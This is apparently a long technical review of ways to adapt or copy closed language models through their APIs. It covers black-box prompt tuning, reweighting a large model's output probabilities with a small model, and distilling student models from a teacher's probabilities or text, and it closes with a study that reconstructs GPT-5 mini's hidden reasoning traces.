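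The soft prompt had 50 positions with 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 in all, which is far too many to tune from scores. Sun and colleagues instead searched over 500 numbers and used a fixed random matrix to expand them into the full prompt. As evidence that this could work, they cite earlier research that tuned a few hundred numbers, expanded in the same way to cover all of RoBERTa's weights, and achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

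The search uses an evolution strategy, a method related to gradient estimation. In each round, it tries 20 candidate prompts drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored best. The search was limited to 8,000 API calls, enough for 400 rounds. Each call scored a candidate on the whole training set of 16 examples per class, so for a task with 14 classes, the search involved about 1.8 million predictions.

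Over seven tasks, hand-written prompts averaged 62.6, Black-Box Tuning 73.0 and full fine-tuning 78.9. Sun and colleagues report that their method outperforms fine-tuning, based on a second version that averaged 83.9. On three tasks that involve comparing two sentences, this version started from a prompt already trained on MNLI, a public dataset of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs. On SNLI, a very similar task, starting from that prompt raised accuracy from 46.6% to 83.8%. The fine-tuned model, which had not been trained on MNLI, scored 54.6%. On the other four tasks, where neither method used MNLI, fine-tuning averaged 90.4 and Black-Box Tuning 87.6. Nearly all of that difference came from the 14-class task, on which fine-tuning scored 98.0% and Black-Box Tuning 87.8%.

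A fairer comparison is with true-gradient tuning of the same kind of soft prompt, which averaged only 63.5. Sun and colleagues suspect that true-gradient tuning overfits the tiny training sets, while the evolution strategy explores more widely. This advantage may not hold in larger searches, though. *ZIP* (2025) tuned prompts of 1, 8 and 64 tokens for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Tuning with true gradients could benefit from the extra tokens, especially at 8, but tuning with estimated gradients became slower and less accurate as the prompt grew, as the theory predicts.

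Black-Box Tuning works only if the service accepts a list of numbers (a soft prompt) as a prompt, which chat APIs do not. *Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* left it out of its tests on GPT-3 for this reason, and *Plum* (2023) left it out of similar tests. BBTv2, the successor to Black-Box Tuning, would need even more access because it inserts prompt vectors at every intermediate layer of the model, as *Derivative-Free Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains. Customers could use these methods if a provider built a service around soft prompts, but they can't use them through a text API.

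### Prompts made of words

The method in *Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* sends only text to the model. For each of 50 positions in the prompt, the user keeps a table of probabilities over 100 candidate words and phrases. A program draws several prompts from the table, sends them to the model with the training examples, and computes a loss for each prompt from the results. It then raises the probabilities of candidates used in prompts with a below-average loss and lowers the probabilities of those used in the other prompts. These updates follow an estimated gradient of the loss with respect to the table's 5,000 probabilities.

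The paper reports tests on four versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. The scores below are averages over eleven classification tasks, each with few training examples.

| GPT-3 version | Hand-written prompt | Examples in the prompt | Tuned prompt | OpenAI's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 28.0 | 32.2 | 36.4 | 37.8 |
| Babbage | 35.6 | 38.1 | 43.0 | 40.7 |
| Curie | 38.1 | 41.6 | 44.8 | 45.0 |
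| Davinci | 44.0 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 57.2 |

On Davinci, the most capable of the four, the tuned prompt achieved most of the gain from fine-tuning and cost $161.50 instead of $423.20. It beat fine-tuning on Babbage, probably because the small training sets make it easy for fine-tuning to overfit. On RoBERTa-large, with a limit of 8,000 calls, the tuned prompt scored 45.8 on the same eleven tasks, compared with 43.1 for Black-Box Tuning and 51.5 for full fine-tuning. Black-Box Tuning thus trailed fine-tuning by more than eight points on this broader set of tasks, a much worse result than its own paper reported.

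The tuned prompts are readable but make no sense. One of them, "as time game second family group company take full at way only", led a model to correctly judge the grammar of a sentence it had misjudged without the prompt.

Simpler searches do about as well as the gradient-based method. In *Plum*'s tests on GPT-3 Babbage, the gradient-based method reached 57.4% accuracy with 10,000 API calls, while hill climbing, which edits the prompt and keeps the edits that help, reached 56.3% with 10,588. Another of *Plum*'s search methods was more accurate than both and used far fewer calls. *ACING* (2024) handles the problem of continuous prompts differently. It has an open model, Vicuna-13B, write prompts in ordinary text, and tests them on closed models such as GPT-4o.

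### Log-probabilities compared with accuracy

None of these results shows how much the log-probabilities contributed. A search can also rank prompts by accuracy, the share of answers that are right, which requires only text replies. Sun and colleagues compared the two on a film-review task and a news task, with 64 training examples per class. Searches guided by probabilities did significantly better than those guided by accuracy. With 128 reviews, accuracy can take only 129 values, and a slightly altered soft prompt will often get exactly the same reviews right, in which case accuracy doesn't indicate which direction to search.

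Newer methods usually have a language model write complete instructions, so the candidates differ much more. *PMPO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with log-probabilities. In each round, the model rewrites its instructions in response to the three training examples with the highest loss, and the method keeps the version that makes the correct answers most probable. Over 20 rounds, it tries at most 240 new prompts, a small fraction of the number Black-Box Tuning needs.

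On 23 reasoning tasks with the open model Qwen2.5-14B, PMPO averaged 80.6%, while EvoPrompt and OPRO, two optimisers that score the model's written answers, averaged 78.0% and 77.0%. On two sets of mathematics problems, PMPO led the next-best method by only about one question per set. The methods also write new prompts differently, so the log-probabilities may not account for all of PMPO's lead on the reasoning tasks. When Zhao and colleagues removed three components that rely on the model's probabilities, accuracy fell to 76.7%. They did not test PMPO with prompts ranked by accuracy and everything else unchanged, which would have been more informative.

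Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowPO*, directly compared accuracy with the log-probability of the correct answers as signals for tuning prompts. They generated 1,000 prompts for six classification tasks and checked how well each signal, measured on the training examples, predicted a prompt's accuracy on new ones. Training accuracy was the better predictor on all six tasks. They had originally planned to optimise the log-probability but switched to accuracy. Their optimiser then averaged 78.7% on these tasks, against 75.2% for GEPA, a strong text-based method in which a language model reflects on mistakes and revises the prompt.

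Log-probability is a more detailed signal but predicts less well because it also rewards confidence. For example, there might be three questions with two possible answers each. With one prompt, the model gives each right answer a probability of 0.55, so it gets all three right, and the log-probabilities add up to −1.79. With another, it gives the right answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.45. It now gets one question wrong, yet the total improves to −0.90, so ranking by log-probability would select the worse prompt.

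The findings of Sun and Cho are compatible if the usefulness of log-probabilities depends on how the search proposes candidates. Log-probabilities can separate candidates that differ by tiny amounts, which accuracy often cannot do. When a language model proposes whole new instructions, accuracy usually separates them well enough, and the extra detail in log-probabilities can mislead. The two signals can also be combined. *ProAPO* (2025), which searches for image classification prompts, ranks candidates by accuracy plus a small term based on the logarithm of the correct label's score, and found that this term reduced overfitting.

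Optimisers that use only text have become more efficient. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) reports results as good as or better than GEPA's with about a third of the tokens, in tests that included the closed model GPT-4.1-mini. Some text-based methods use "textual gradients", which are a language model's written criticisms of a prompt rather than estimates of a slope. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that these methods often improve performance but that the gradient analogy does not accurately explain their behaviour.

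The methods that do use log-probabilities face a further obstacle on closed models. PMPO needs scores for the correct answer even if the model would not have written it, so Zhao and colleagues advise against running the full method on commercial APIs that score only generated tokens. Doing so may be unnecessary, because they found that prompts tuned on the open model Qwen2.5-32B also improved the results of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o on a task about following directions. On the same task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.0% with a prompt tuned on the larger Qwen model and only 80.0% with one tuned on its own log-probabilities. These results from a single task suggest that a good prompt depends less on the particular model's scores than the early work assumed.

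## Experiments on steering a closed model by reweighting its output probabilities

Output reweighting steers a closed model by changing its output instead of tuning its prompt. The large model stays frozen, and a small model that the user controls shifts the large model's token probabilities at each step.

The simplest version multiplies the two models' probabilities. Suppose the closed model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the small model gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The products are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.01, and dividing them by their sum, 0.34, gives combined probabilities of about 0.35, 0.62 and 0.03. The second token is now more likely than the first. The third has dropped to 0.03, although both models gave it 0.1, because multiplying makes a token that is unlikely in both models even less likely.

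That last effect causes problems if the small model is an ordinary language model. Two such models assign similar probabilities to most English text, so multiplying their probabilities counts the same evidence twice and exaggerates the patterns they share. The small model should supply only a correction, and the methods below differ mainly in how they obtain it.

### Transferring the effect of fine-tuning

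One solution is to use the small model twice, before and after fine-tuning, and apply only the difference. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, called this emulated fine-tuning. A few months later Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the same formula under the name proxy-tuning:

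$$p \propto p_{\text{large}} \times \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}}{p_{\text{untuned}}}$$

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. In the tea example, the large model gives *tea*, *coffee* and *water* probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose a small model gave them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before fine-tuning on orders from a café where most people drink water, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 afterwards. Fine-tuning multiplied the probability of *tea* by 0.4 and that of *water* by 2.5, and left that of *coffee* unchanged. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the same factors and rescaling gives about 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31.

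Mitchell and colleagues derive the formula by treating fine-tuning as a search for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution gives each reply *y* the probability

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto p_{\text{untuned}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *r* is the reward and *β* the strength of the penalty. It follows that anyone who has both versions of a model can work out the reward, apart from a constant, from the ratio of their probabilities. Emulated fine-tuning takes this reward from the small models and applies it to the large one. The derivation concerns whole replies, however, and nobody can rescale over every possible reply, so the software rescales at each token instead. That makes the result an approximation. The formula also takes for granted that a change learned by a small model suits a large one.

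The user can make the correction stronger or weaker without retraining. Liu and colleagues varied its strength on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the answers became more truthful as the strength increased. But the answers were most informative at a strength of only 0.4, perhaps because a stronger correction leads the model to decline more questions.

### How much the large model contributes

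Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on Llama 2. Meta released both untuned base models and chat models, so they could compare the results with real fine-tuning. They steered the base model with 70 billion weights (70B) using two versions of the 7B model. Across five measures of instruction-following, arithmetic, toxicity and truthfulness, steering closed an average of 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and Meta's 70B chat model. They also tried small models tuned for programming and for two specific tasks.

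| Test (higher is better) | 70B base | 7B tuned, alone | 70B steered | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Arithmetic problems, chat tuning | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Arithmetic problems, task tuning | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| Trivia questions, task tuning | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
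| Programming (CodexEval) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Programming (DS-1000) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

The 88% figure overstates the effect of steering. The 70B base model scored only 3.7 on open-ended instructions because base models tend to continue a request instead of answering it, while the 7B chat model scored 82.5 on its own. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap, so an outsider who can run it needs the large model only for the remaining improvement. In programming, the steered model beat the small one on one test and lost to it on the other. The trivia result is the most impressive in the table, since the steered model nearly matched direct tuning and scored well above the small model.

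Mitchell and colleagues used a stricter scale, on which the small tuned model scores zero and the large tuned model scores one. Averaged over three families of open models, steering achieved nearly 70% of the possible gain in factual accuracy and a smaller share of the gain in helpfulness. This fits their view that a model acquires most of its factual knowledge in its original training, where size helps, while fine-tuning teaches it how to respond. GPT-4 graded the responses to 256 prompts from each of two datasets. In a check of 100 answers, GPT-4 and human graders agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error, although GPT-4 was right in 77% of the disagreements that the researchers examined closely.

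In all of these tests, the large model was an untuned base model. Companies mostly sell models they have already tuned to follow instructions, so an outsider could not expect a gain close to the jump from 3.7 to 88.0.

### Training the small model with the large one

Proxy-tuning fine-tunes the small model alone, without accounting for what the large model can already do. Plugin, the method of Hiranandani and colleagues, computes the loss from the two models' combined probability of the correct token, and backpropagation updates only the small model. The loss is low where the large model already predicts the right token, so training concentrates on the large model's mistakes. Plugin also doesn't need an untuned copy of the small model to divide by.

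Hiranandani and colleagues justify this with an idea from research on mislabelled data. They treat the large model as if it had learned from a corrupted version of the user's texts, with some tokens replaced by others. Fully undoing the corruption would take one number for every pair of tokens, or about 10 billion for a vocabulary of 100,000. They keep only one factor per token and use a small language model to recalculate it at each position. They prove that the estimated correction approaches the best available one as the amount of training text grows, but the proof assumes that the correction varies smoothly, which is hard to check for a neural network.

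The experiments tested Plugin on four writing tasks. In E2E NLG and Web NLG, the model writes sentences that express structured data. In CommonGen, it writes a sentence that uses given words, and in the fourth task it writes product descriptions for Adidas. The large models were Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of GPT-2, and the small model usually had one layer. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B and use ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 1.

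| Task | Large model alone | With three examples in the prompt | Small model alone | Plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E NLG | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Web NLG | 0.398 | 0.465 | 0.288 | 0.487 |
| CommonGen | 0.249 | 0.312 | 0.340 | 0.504 |
| Adidas | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.175 | 0.176 |

On the first three tasks, Plugin beat both the large model and the small model alone, by a wide margin on CommonGen. Averaging the two models' probabilities with a fixed weight, instead of multiplying them, scored only 0.298 on CommonGen. On the Adidas descriptions, Plugin was no better than the small model alone. Three people who compared 100 of these descriptions preferred Plugin's in 81% of cases, but they compared Plugin with the large model given three examples in its prompt, not with the small model.

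Reweighting also combines well with prompt tuning. On E2E NLG with GPT-2 XL, the word-based prompts from the previous section scored 0.229 on BLEU, another overlap measure, while Plugin scored 0.247 and the two together scored 0.453. In another test, after the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B only on descriptions of infrastructure, just 18% of its sentences were about people, even when the task called for them. Plugin raised the share to 71%. Hiranandani and colleagues warn that their method may struggle with complex reasoning, which none of the four tasks tests, because it leaves the large model's internal processing unchanged.

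Training on combined output requires the large model to process every training example. Xie and colleagues reduced the number of calls with a method they call GP-filter. They query the large model on about 1% of the training examples, selected for variety, and fit a Gaussian process to its outputs. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts unknown values from known values at similar inputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Its predictions replace the large model's outputs for the rest of the training, except where the uncertainty is high and the software queries the large model instead. GP-filter made between 1.4% and 1.6% as many calls as Consistent Proxy Tuning, an earlier method that queries the large model on every example.

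The table gives average accuracy over eleven sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with open models standing in for the closed one.

| Large model (small model) | Large, untuned | Small, fully fine-tuned | Proxy-tuning | Consistent Proxy Tuning | GP-filter | Large, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (7B) | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 (v0.1) | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
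| Qwen3 14B (8B) | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B (14B) | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 94.1 |

GP-filter raised Llama 2's score from 55.9% to 86.9%, but the fine-tuned 7B model scored 85.3% without the larger one. GP-filter beat the small model by 1.3 to 1.7 points in three of the four families and fell slightly short of it in the fourth. Ordinary proxy-tuning did worse than the small model in all four, and with Qwen3 it also did worse than the unmodified large model. Training the small model on the combined output therefore seems worthwhile for anyone who intends to combine the two, but it is less clear whether combining them is worthwhile compared with using the small model alone.

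One of Xie and colleagues' own experiments adds to this doubt. On a test of grammatical judgement with 8,551 training examples, accuracy held up even when the Gaussian process had learned from only two calls to the large model. Xie and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian process had captured the broad structure of the large model's outputs. But two calls can convey very little structure, and a simpler explanation is that the small model learned the task from the labelled examples.

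### One bias for every context

Cohen and colleagues learn a single list of logit biases, one for each token in the vocabulary, and add it to the large model's logits at every step of every reply, so they don't need a second model when generating text.

Their objective is the same as in Mitchell and colleagues' derivation, a high average reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best correction to a token's logit is then

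$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\tau}\right]$$

where *r* is the reward, *τ* is the strength of the penalty, and the average is over the replies that the original model would write after choosing that token. This number depends on the text so far. If the next digit of a solution should be 7, the best correction raises 7, and in the next problem it might raise 4 and lower 7. A fixed list has to treat 7 the same way in both. Cohen and colleagues prove that a fixed list matches the ideal correction only if the ideal pattern is the same in every context, and that the possible loss grows with the departure from this condition and with the length of the reply.

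To estimate the list, they sample replies from the model and grade them. A token's score rises each time it appears in a correct reply, and rises more if the model had given it a low probability at that point. Without this adjustment, common words would score highly just for being common.

The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 30.30% to 33.14% over 5,000 questions, a small gain but probably a real one. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 22.20% to 28.90%, but the test had only 45 questions, so the model went from 10 correct answers to 13. Guessing among the four options would give about 11. The gain was less clear on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the unmodified model scored 33.89%. Fine-tuning part of the model's weights with reinforcement learning gave better results, including 14 correct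 answers on GPQA.

The list of learned biases made 137 of the tokens that appeared in the steered replies more likely and 5,602 less likely. The strongest increases included markers that end the reply, and the strongest decreases included *Question*, *Lesson* and *Examples*, which often lead into a new exercise. The gain on MATH therefore seems to come from helping the model finish a solution without moving on to something else, and the list seems to do little to improve the mathematics itself. A second list, trained to shorten replies, cut Llama's average reply on MATH from 941 tokens to 864, while fine-tuning cut it to 466.

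### What an API would have to provide

All these methods except the fixed list of biases need new probabilities from the large model for each token. The combination often picks a token the large model would not have picked, so the user has to send back the text with that token added and ask the model to continue. If each call resends the prompt and the reply so far, a 300-token reply to a 100-token prompt takes 300 calls and about 75,000 input tokens.

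The extra computation is modest for someone who runs all the models. Each token takes one pass through the large model and two through small ones, and Mitchell and colleagues made generation about 2.5 times as fast by using the small tuned model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. But checking a draft requires probabilities for text the user supplies, which OpenAI's chat API does not return. Training Plugin requires the same kind of access.

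The formulas also require probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and a top-20 list can omit tokens that matter. When Liu and colleagues tuned a small model on arithmetic solutions, it learned to put four hash signs before the final answer. More than 99.7% of the steered model's solutions then did the same, although the large model had not been tuned on that format. The large model's top-20 list might omit such an unlikely token, leaving the user no probability to multiply.

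Multiplying probabilities token by token requires the models to share a vocabulary. The small model can come from another company if it uses the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. OpenAI has published some of its tokenizers. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the requirement by combining predictions for single bytes, which in English are roughly single characters. Llama-3.1-8B, steered by two 1B models from the OLMo 2 family, consistently beat both its unsteered version and the tuned 1B model. Working in bytes doesn't make an API's short lists of token probabilities more useful, because the probability that the next byte is "w" generally depends on every token that begins with "w", including those the API leaves out.

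| Method | Needed from the large model in training | Needed for each reply | Trial on a commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning | nothing | full logits at every token, shared vocabulary | GPT-3.5, one-letter answers |
| Emulated fine-tuning | nothing | full log-probabilities at every token, shared vocabulary | none |
| Plugin | full probabilities on the user's texts | full probabilities at every token, shared vocabulary | none |
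| GP-filter | logits for about 1% of the examples | logits for the possible answers, matching tokens | Qwen-Plus, yes-or-no answers |
| Fixed logit bias | sampled replies and the probability of each chosen token | a bias on every token | none |

The fixed list of biases comes closest to what commercial services offer, since OpenAI documents both log-probabilities for generated tokens and a logit bias setting. However, Cohen and colleagues applied biases to the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama, on open models they ran themselves. They did not test whether a commercial service would accept a list that long.

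The two commercial trials avoided most of these obstacles by using questions with one-token answers. In 2024, GPT-3.5's API returned five log-probabilities per position and could not continue a partly written reply, so Liu and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions about recent news and reweighted only the letters A to D. They trained Llama 2 7B on ten news articles retrieved for each question, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Applying Llama's correction to GPT-3.5 raised that model's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers out of some 3,500. Even a much weaker model could therefore improve a stronger one. But the articles came from searches for the test questions, which is close to a best case, and the reported comparison does not include GPT-3.5 with the articles pasted into its prompt.

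Xie and colleagues tested GP-filter on Qwen-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba, through an API that returned the top five log-probabilities. The task was to judge whether one passage implies another. Five log-probabilities were enough because the words *yes* and *no* were nearly always among them. With 31 calls for training and a Qwen3 14B model as the small partner, accuracy rose from 90.91% (250 of 275 questions) to 93.45% (257). Ten worked examples in the prompt, which require no log-probabilities, gave 252 correct answers. A difference of a few questions could be partly luck, and neither trial tested the writing of full sentences.

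Liu and colleagues urge companies to share at least their models' output probabilities, and Hiranandani and colleagues argue for sharing full logits as a compromise. Under this compromise, the company would keep its weights private, and customers could adapt the model to their own style without handing over confidential data for the provider to train on. But Plugin passes every training text through the large model, so customers would still have to send those texts to the provider, which weakens the confidentiality argument. Because of the softmax bottleneck, full logits would also reveal more about the model than many companies want to disclose.

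Even with all this access, the user would have a steered combination, not a tuned model of their own. Each reply would still require the provider's model, at the provider's price. A Plugin correction fits the model it was trained with, so an update to that model could make the correction less accurate. If the provider stopped returning probabilities, the user would be left with only the small model. In the Qwen-Plus trial, the small model alone answered 254 of the 275 questions correctly, three fewer than the combination.

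## Experiments on training a copy from probabilities or from text

A trained copy, unlike reweighted output, needs no further access to the closed model. Nie and colleagues compared two ways of training students on the same mathematics problems and found that they learned far more from the teacher's written solutions than from its probabilities, even though a list of probabilities contains more information than the single word the teacher chose.

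### Why a probability teaches more than a word

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, is the usual reference for distillation from probabilities, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. In the tea example, suppose the student starts by giving *tea*, *coffee* and *water* a probability of one third each, while the teacher gives them 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The table lists the slope of the student's loss for each logit, and training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its slope.

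| Token | Slope if the student sees only the word *tea* | Slope if it sees the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| *tea* | −0.667 | −0.332 |
| *coffee* | 0.333 | 0.088 |
| *water* | 0.333 | 0.243 |

Training on only the word the teacher produced pushes *coffee* and *water* down equally hard, although the teacher gives *coffee* nearly three times the probability of *water*. Training on the teacher's probabilities pushes *water* down much faster than *coffee*, because the slope for each word is the student's probability minus the teacher's.

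The student can learn the same thing from text, but it needs many replies. The teacher writes *coffee* about one time in four and *water* about one time in eleven, so the slopes from many replies average out to the right-hand column, which one list of probabilities gives immediately. In ten replies, there is a 27% chance that *water* turns up at least as often as *coffee*, in which case the student learns the wrong order or none.

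This advantage holds at any single position in a text, but in the experiment by Nie and colleagues, the choice of which positions the student learned from mattered more.

### Three ways to copy a small mathematics model

Nie and colleagues made a teacher by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, which come with worked solutions. This raised its accuracy on 500 test problems from 4.0% to 44.6%. The student was Qwen3-0.6B without this fine-tuning, so capability recovery is 0% at an accuracy of 4.0% and 100% at 44.6%.

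The researchers then trained students on different outputs from this teacher. The results are averages over three runs.

| What the student learned from | Test problems solved | Capability recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, no teacher | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top-k log-probabilities on GSM8K problems | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full logits on GSM8K problems | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96.1% |
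| Written solutions and logits together | 45.7% | 102.6% |

The top-k log-probabilities barely helped. Students that used them recovered between 7.9% and 14.3% in the three runs, compared with 8.4% for a student with no teacher. A student trained on full logits got about 134 of 500 answers right, while one trained on the written solutions got 215, eight fewer than the teacher. Adding logits to the solutions gained about 13 more, which suggests that probabilities can still help a little once the student has the text.

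However, the students trained on probabilities alone were given them only for the text of the problems, not for the solutions. For example, a problem might read "A café sells 12 cups of tea at $3 each. How much does it earn?" Such a student could learn the probability the teacher gave to *cups* after "A café sells 12", but not what the teacher would write after "12 × 3 =", which is part of the solution. The student trained on text was given the whole solution.

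So the experiment compares probabilities on the questions with words in the answers. It does not show that a copy learns more from a word than from a probability at the same position. Nie and colleagues state this limit, and they treat an outsider who has the teacher's probabilities throughout a reply as equivalent to one who has the reply. An API like OpenAI's, which returns log-probabilities for the tokens it generates, always supplies the text along with them, so the last two rows of the table are more relevant to it than the second.

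The student learned surprisingly much from full logits on the questions, probably because it began with the same weights as the teacher. Training it to match the teacher's probabilities on the questions may therefore change its weights in a similar way to the training that gave the teacher its skill, and so transfer some of that skill. This may not work for a student from another model family.

### A close match without the skill

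The student trained on full logits closed 99% of the gap to the teacher's distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but recovered only 56% of the teacher's skill. The top-k student closed 98.4% of the gap but recovered almost none of the skill. A student can match the distribution this closely and still lack the skill because the divergence is an average over tokens, while a correct solution may depend on one or two of them.

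Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, and the student agrees perfectly with the teacher on 99. At the remaining position, where the calculation happens, the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 and a wrong digit 0.1, and the student reverses these probabilities. The student would then get the answer right one time in ten, compared with nine in ten for the teacher. Yet the divergence of 1.76 at that position averages out to only about 0.018 over the whole solution, which looks like an excellent match and is close to the 0.016 that Nie and colleagues measured for the top-k student.

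The comparison is also flawed because the researchers measured the 98.4% and 99% on Wikipedia text, where a mathematics teacher and its own base model may already hardly differ. They describe these figures as a check that the student had not drifted, and advise relying on them less than on the recovery figures. The 99% therefore does not mean that the student matched the teacher on mathematics.

The student that learned from full logits on Wikipedia text is a cleaner case. It closed 96.9% of the gap on similar text but recovered 15.3% of the mathematical skill. Almost none of that training involved arithmetic. Using the same method on GSM8K problems raised recovery by 41 points, about as much as the 45-point difference between top-k and full logits on those problems.

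A student can also match its teacher poorly and still gain some of its skill. With Wikipedia text as training data, the simplest top-k method produced a student further from the teacher than one with no teacher, yet it recovered 27.8% of the skill. A more elaborate method closed 60% of the gap but recovered only 7.2% of the skill. In a related test with 20 tokens revealed, the simple method's student agreed with the teacher on the most likely token 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the elaborate method's student. The mathematics test always took the most likely token, so errors among the unlikely ones would not have lowered the simple student's score much.

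### Programming

Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher they had fine-tuned on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Fine-tuning raised the share of the teacher's programs that passed the tests from 2.0% to 29.0%.

| What the student learned from | Recovery, mathematics | Recovery, programming |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k log-probabilities | 11.8% | 46.3% |
| Full logits | 56.5% | 44.4% |
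| Text written by the teacher | 96.1% | 100.0% |

In programming, the top-k student recovered nearly half the skill. Full logits gave no clear improvement, since the two-point difference is well within the variation between runs. The gap between top-k access and text was 54 points in programming and 84 in mathematics. The gap between full logits and text was 56 points in programming and 40 in mathematics, so the gap was smaller in programming only for top-k lists.

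The researchers attribute the difference to the forms the two skills take. A school mathematics problem usually needs several written steps, each depending on the last, and a student that never sees those steps has little to learn them from. More of what the programming teacher had learned seems to have shown up in its probabilities on the task descriptions. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Each programming task also came with one example of a correct result as a hint, and the student may have improved partly by learning to use it. The teacher passed only 29% of the tests, so a recovery of 46% means the student passed about 14%.

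### A favourable case for the student

Copying was easier in these experiments than it would be for a real outsider. The teacher and student had the same architecture, vocabulary and starting weights, and the student had to learn only one narrow skill. Both models had 0.6 billion weights, a tiny fraction of a commercial model's. Nie and colleagues therefore regard their recovery figures as something like an upper bound.

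One experiment used models of different sizes, with a 1.7B Qwen3 teacher, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, training the 0.6B student. Top-k methods matched the teacher's distribution no better than training without a teacher, and full logits reduced the divergence only from 0.559 to 0.512. With Llama teachers and students of equal size, full logits closed 77% of the gap for the 1B model and 60% for the 3B model, while the best top-k method closed 54% and 40%. None of these tests measured whether the student gained any of the teacher's skills, so it is still unknown how well skills transfer across model sizes and families.

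The mathematical skill was not really secret either, because the teacher had learned it from a public dataset. An outsider could have trained on the same 7,473 problems without a teacher. This doesn't affect the comparison between outputs, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about skills for which no public solutions exist.

### Learning from replies alone

Most attempts to copy a closed model have used text. *SODA* (2026) calls training on a teacher's written replies the dominant approach when an API returns only text, and traces it to a 2016 paper by Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush.

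One weakness is that the student trains only on text the teacher wrote. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has no training example of what to do next. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own replies and learn from feedback on them. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that when the teacher returns only text, its probabilities for the student's words are unavailable, so the feedback has to come from comparing the replies.

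*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (the student), to imitate GPT-5-Chat (the teacher). Another model learned to tell their replies apart, and the student earned a higher reward the harder its replies were to distinguish from the teacher's. The student became comparable to the teacher on a test of everyday chat requests, and the method consistently beat ordinary training on the teacher's replies.

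The result shows that an outsider can imitate a commercial model well without probabilities, at least in conversation. However, GPT-4o graded the replies, and it might have given high scores to a student trained to sound like an OpenAI model because of its style. Everyday requests also reveal less of the difference between a 14B model and a much stronger one than difficult mathematics does. "Comparable" therefore doesn't imply that the student had acquired GPT-5-Chat's general abilities.

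### Reconstructed reasoning from GPT-5 mini

Commercial providers generally hide their models' reasoning traces. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) estimated that GPT-5 mini's hidden traces averaged about 3,200 tokens, while the summaries shown to users averaged about 690. They generated substitute traces from the model's answers and summaries, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They report that this raised the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 56.8% to 77.6%.

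The lower figure comes from a student that had trained on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries, and this training had made it worse. Before any training, the student scored 71.2%.

| Training material for Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers | 58.0% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and reconstructed traces | 77.6% | 42.3% |
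| DeepSeek-R1's answers and real traces | 79.8% | 44.8% |

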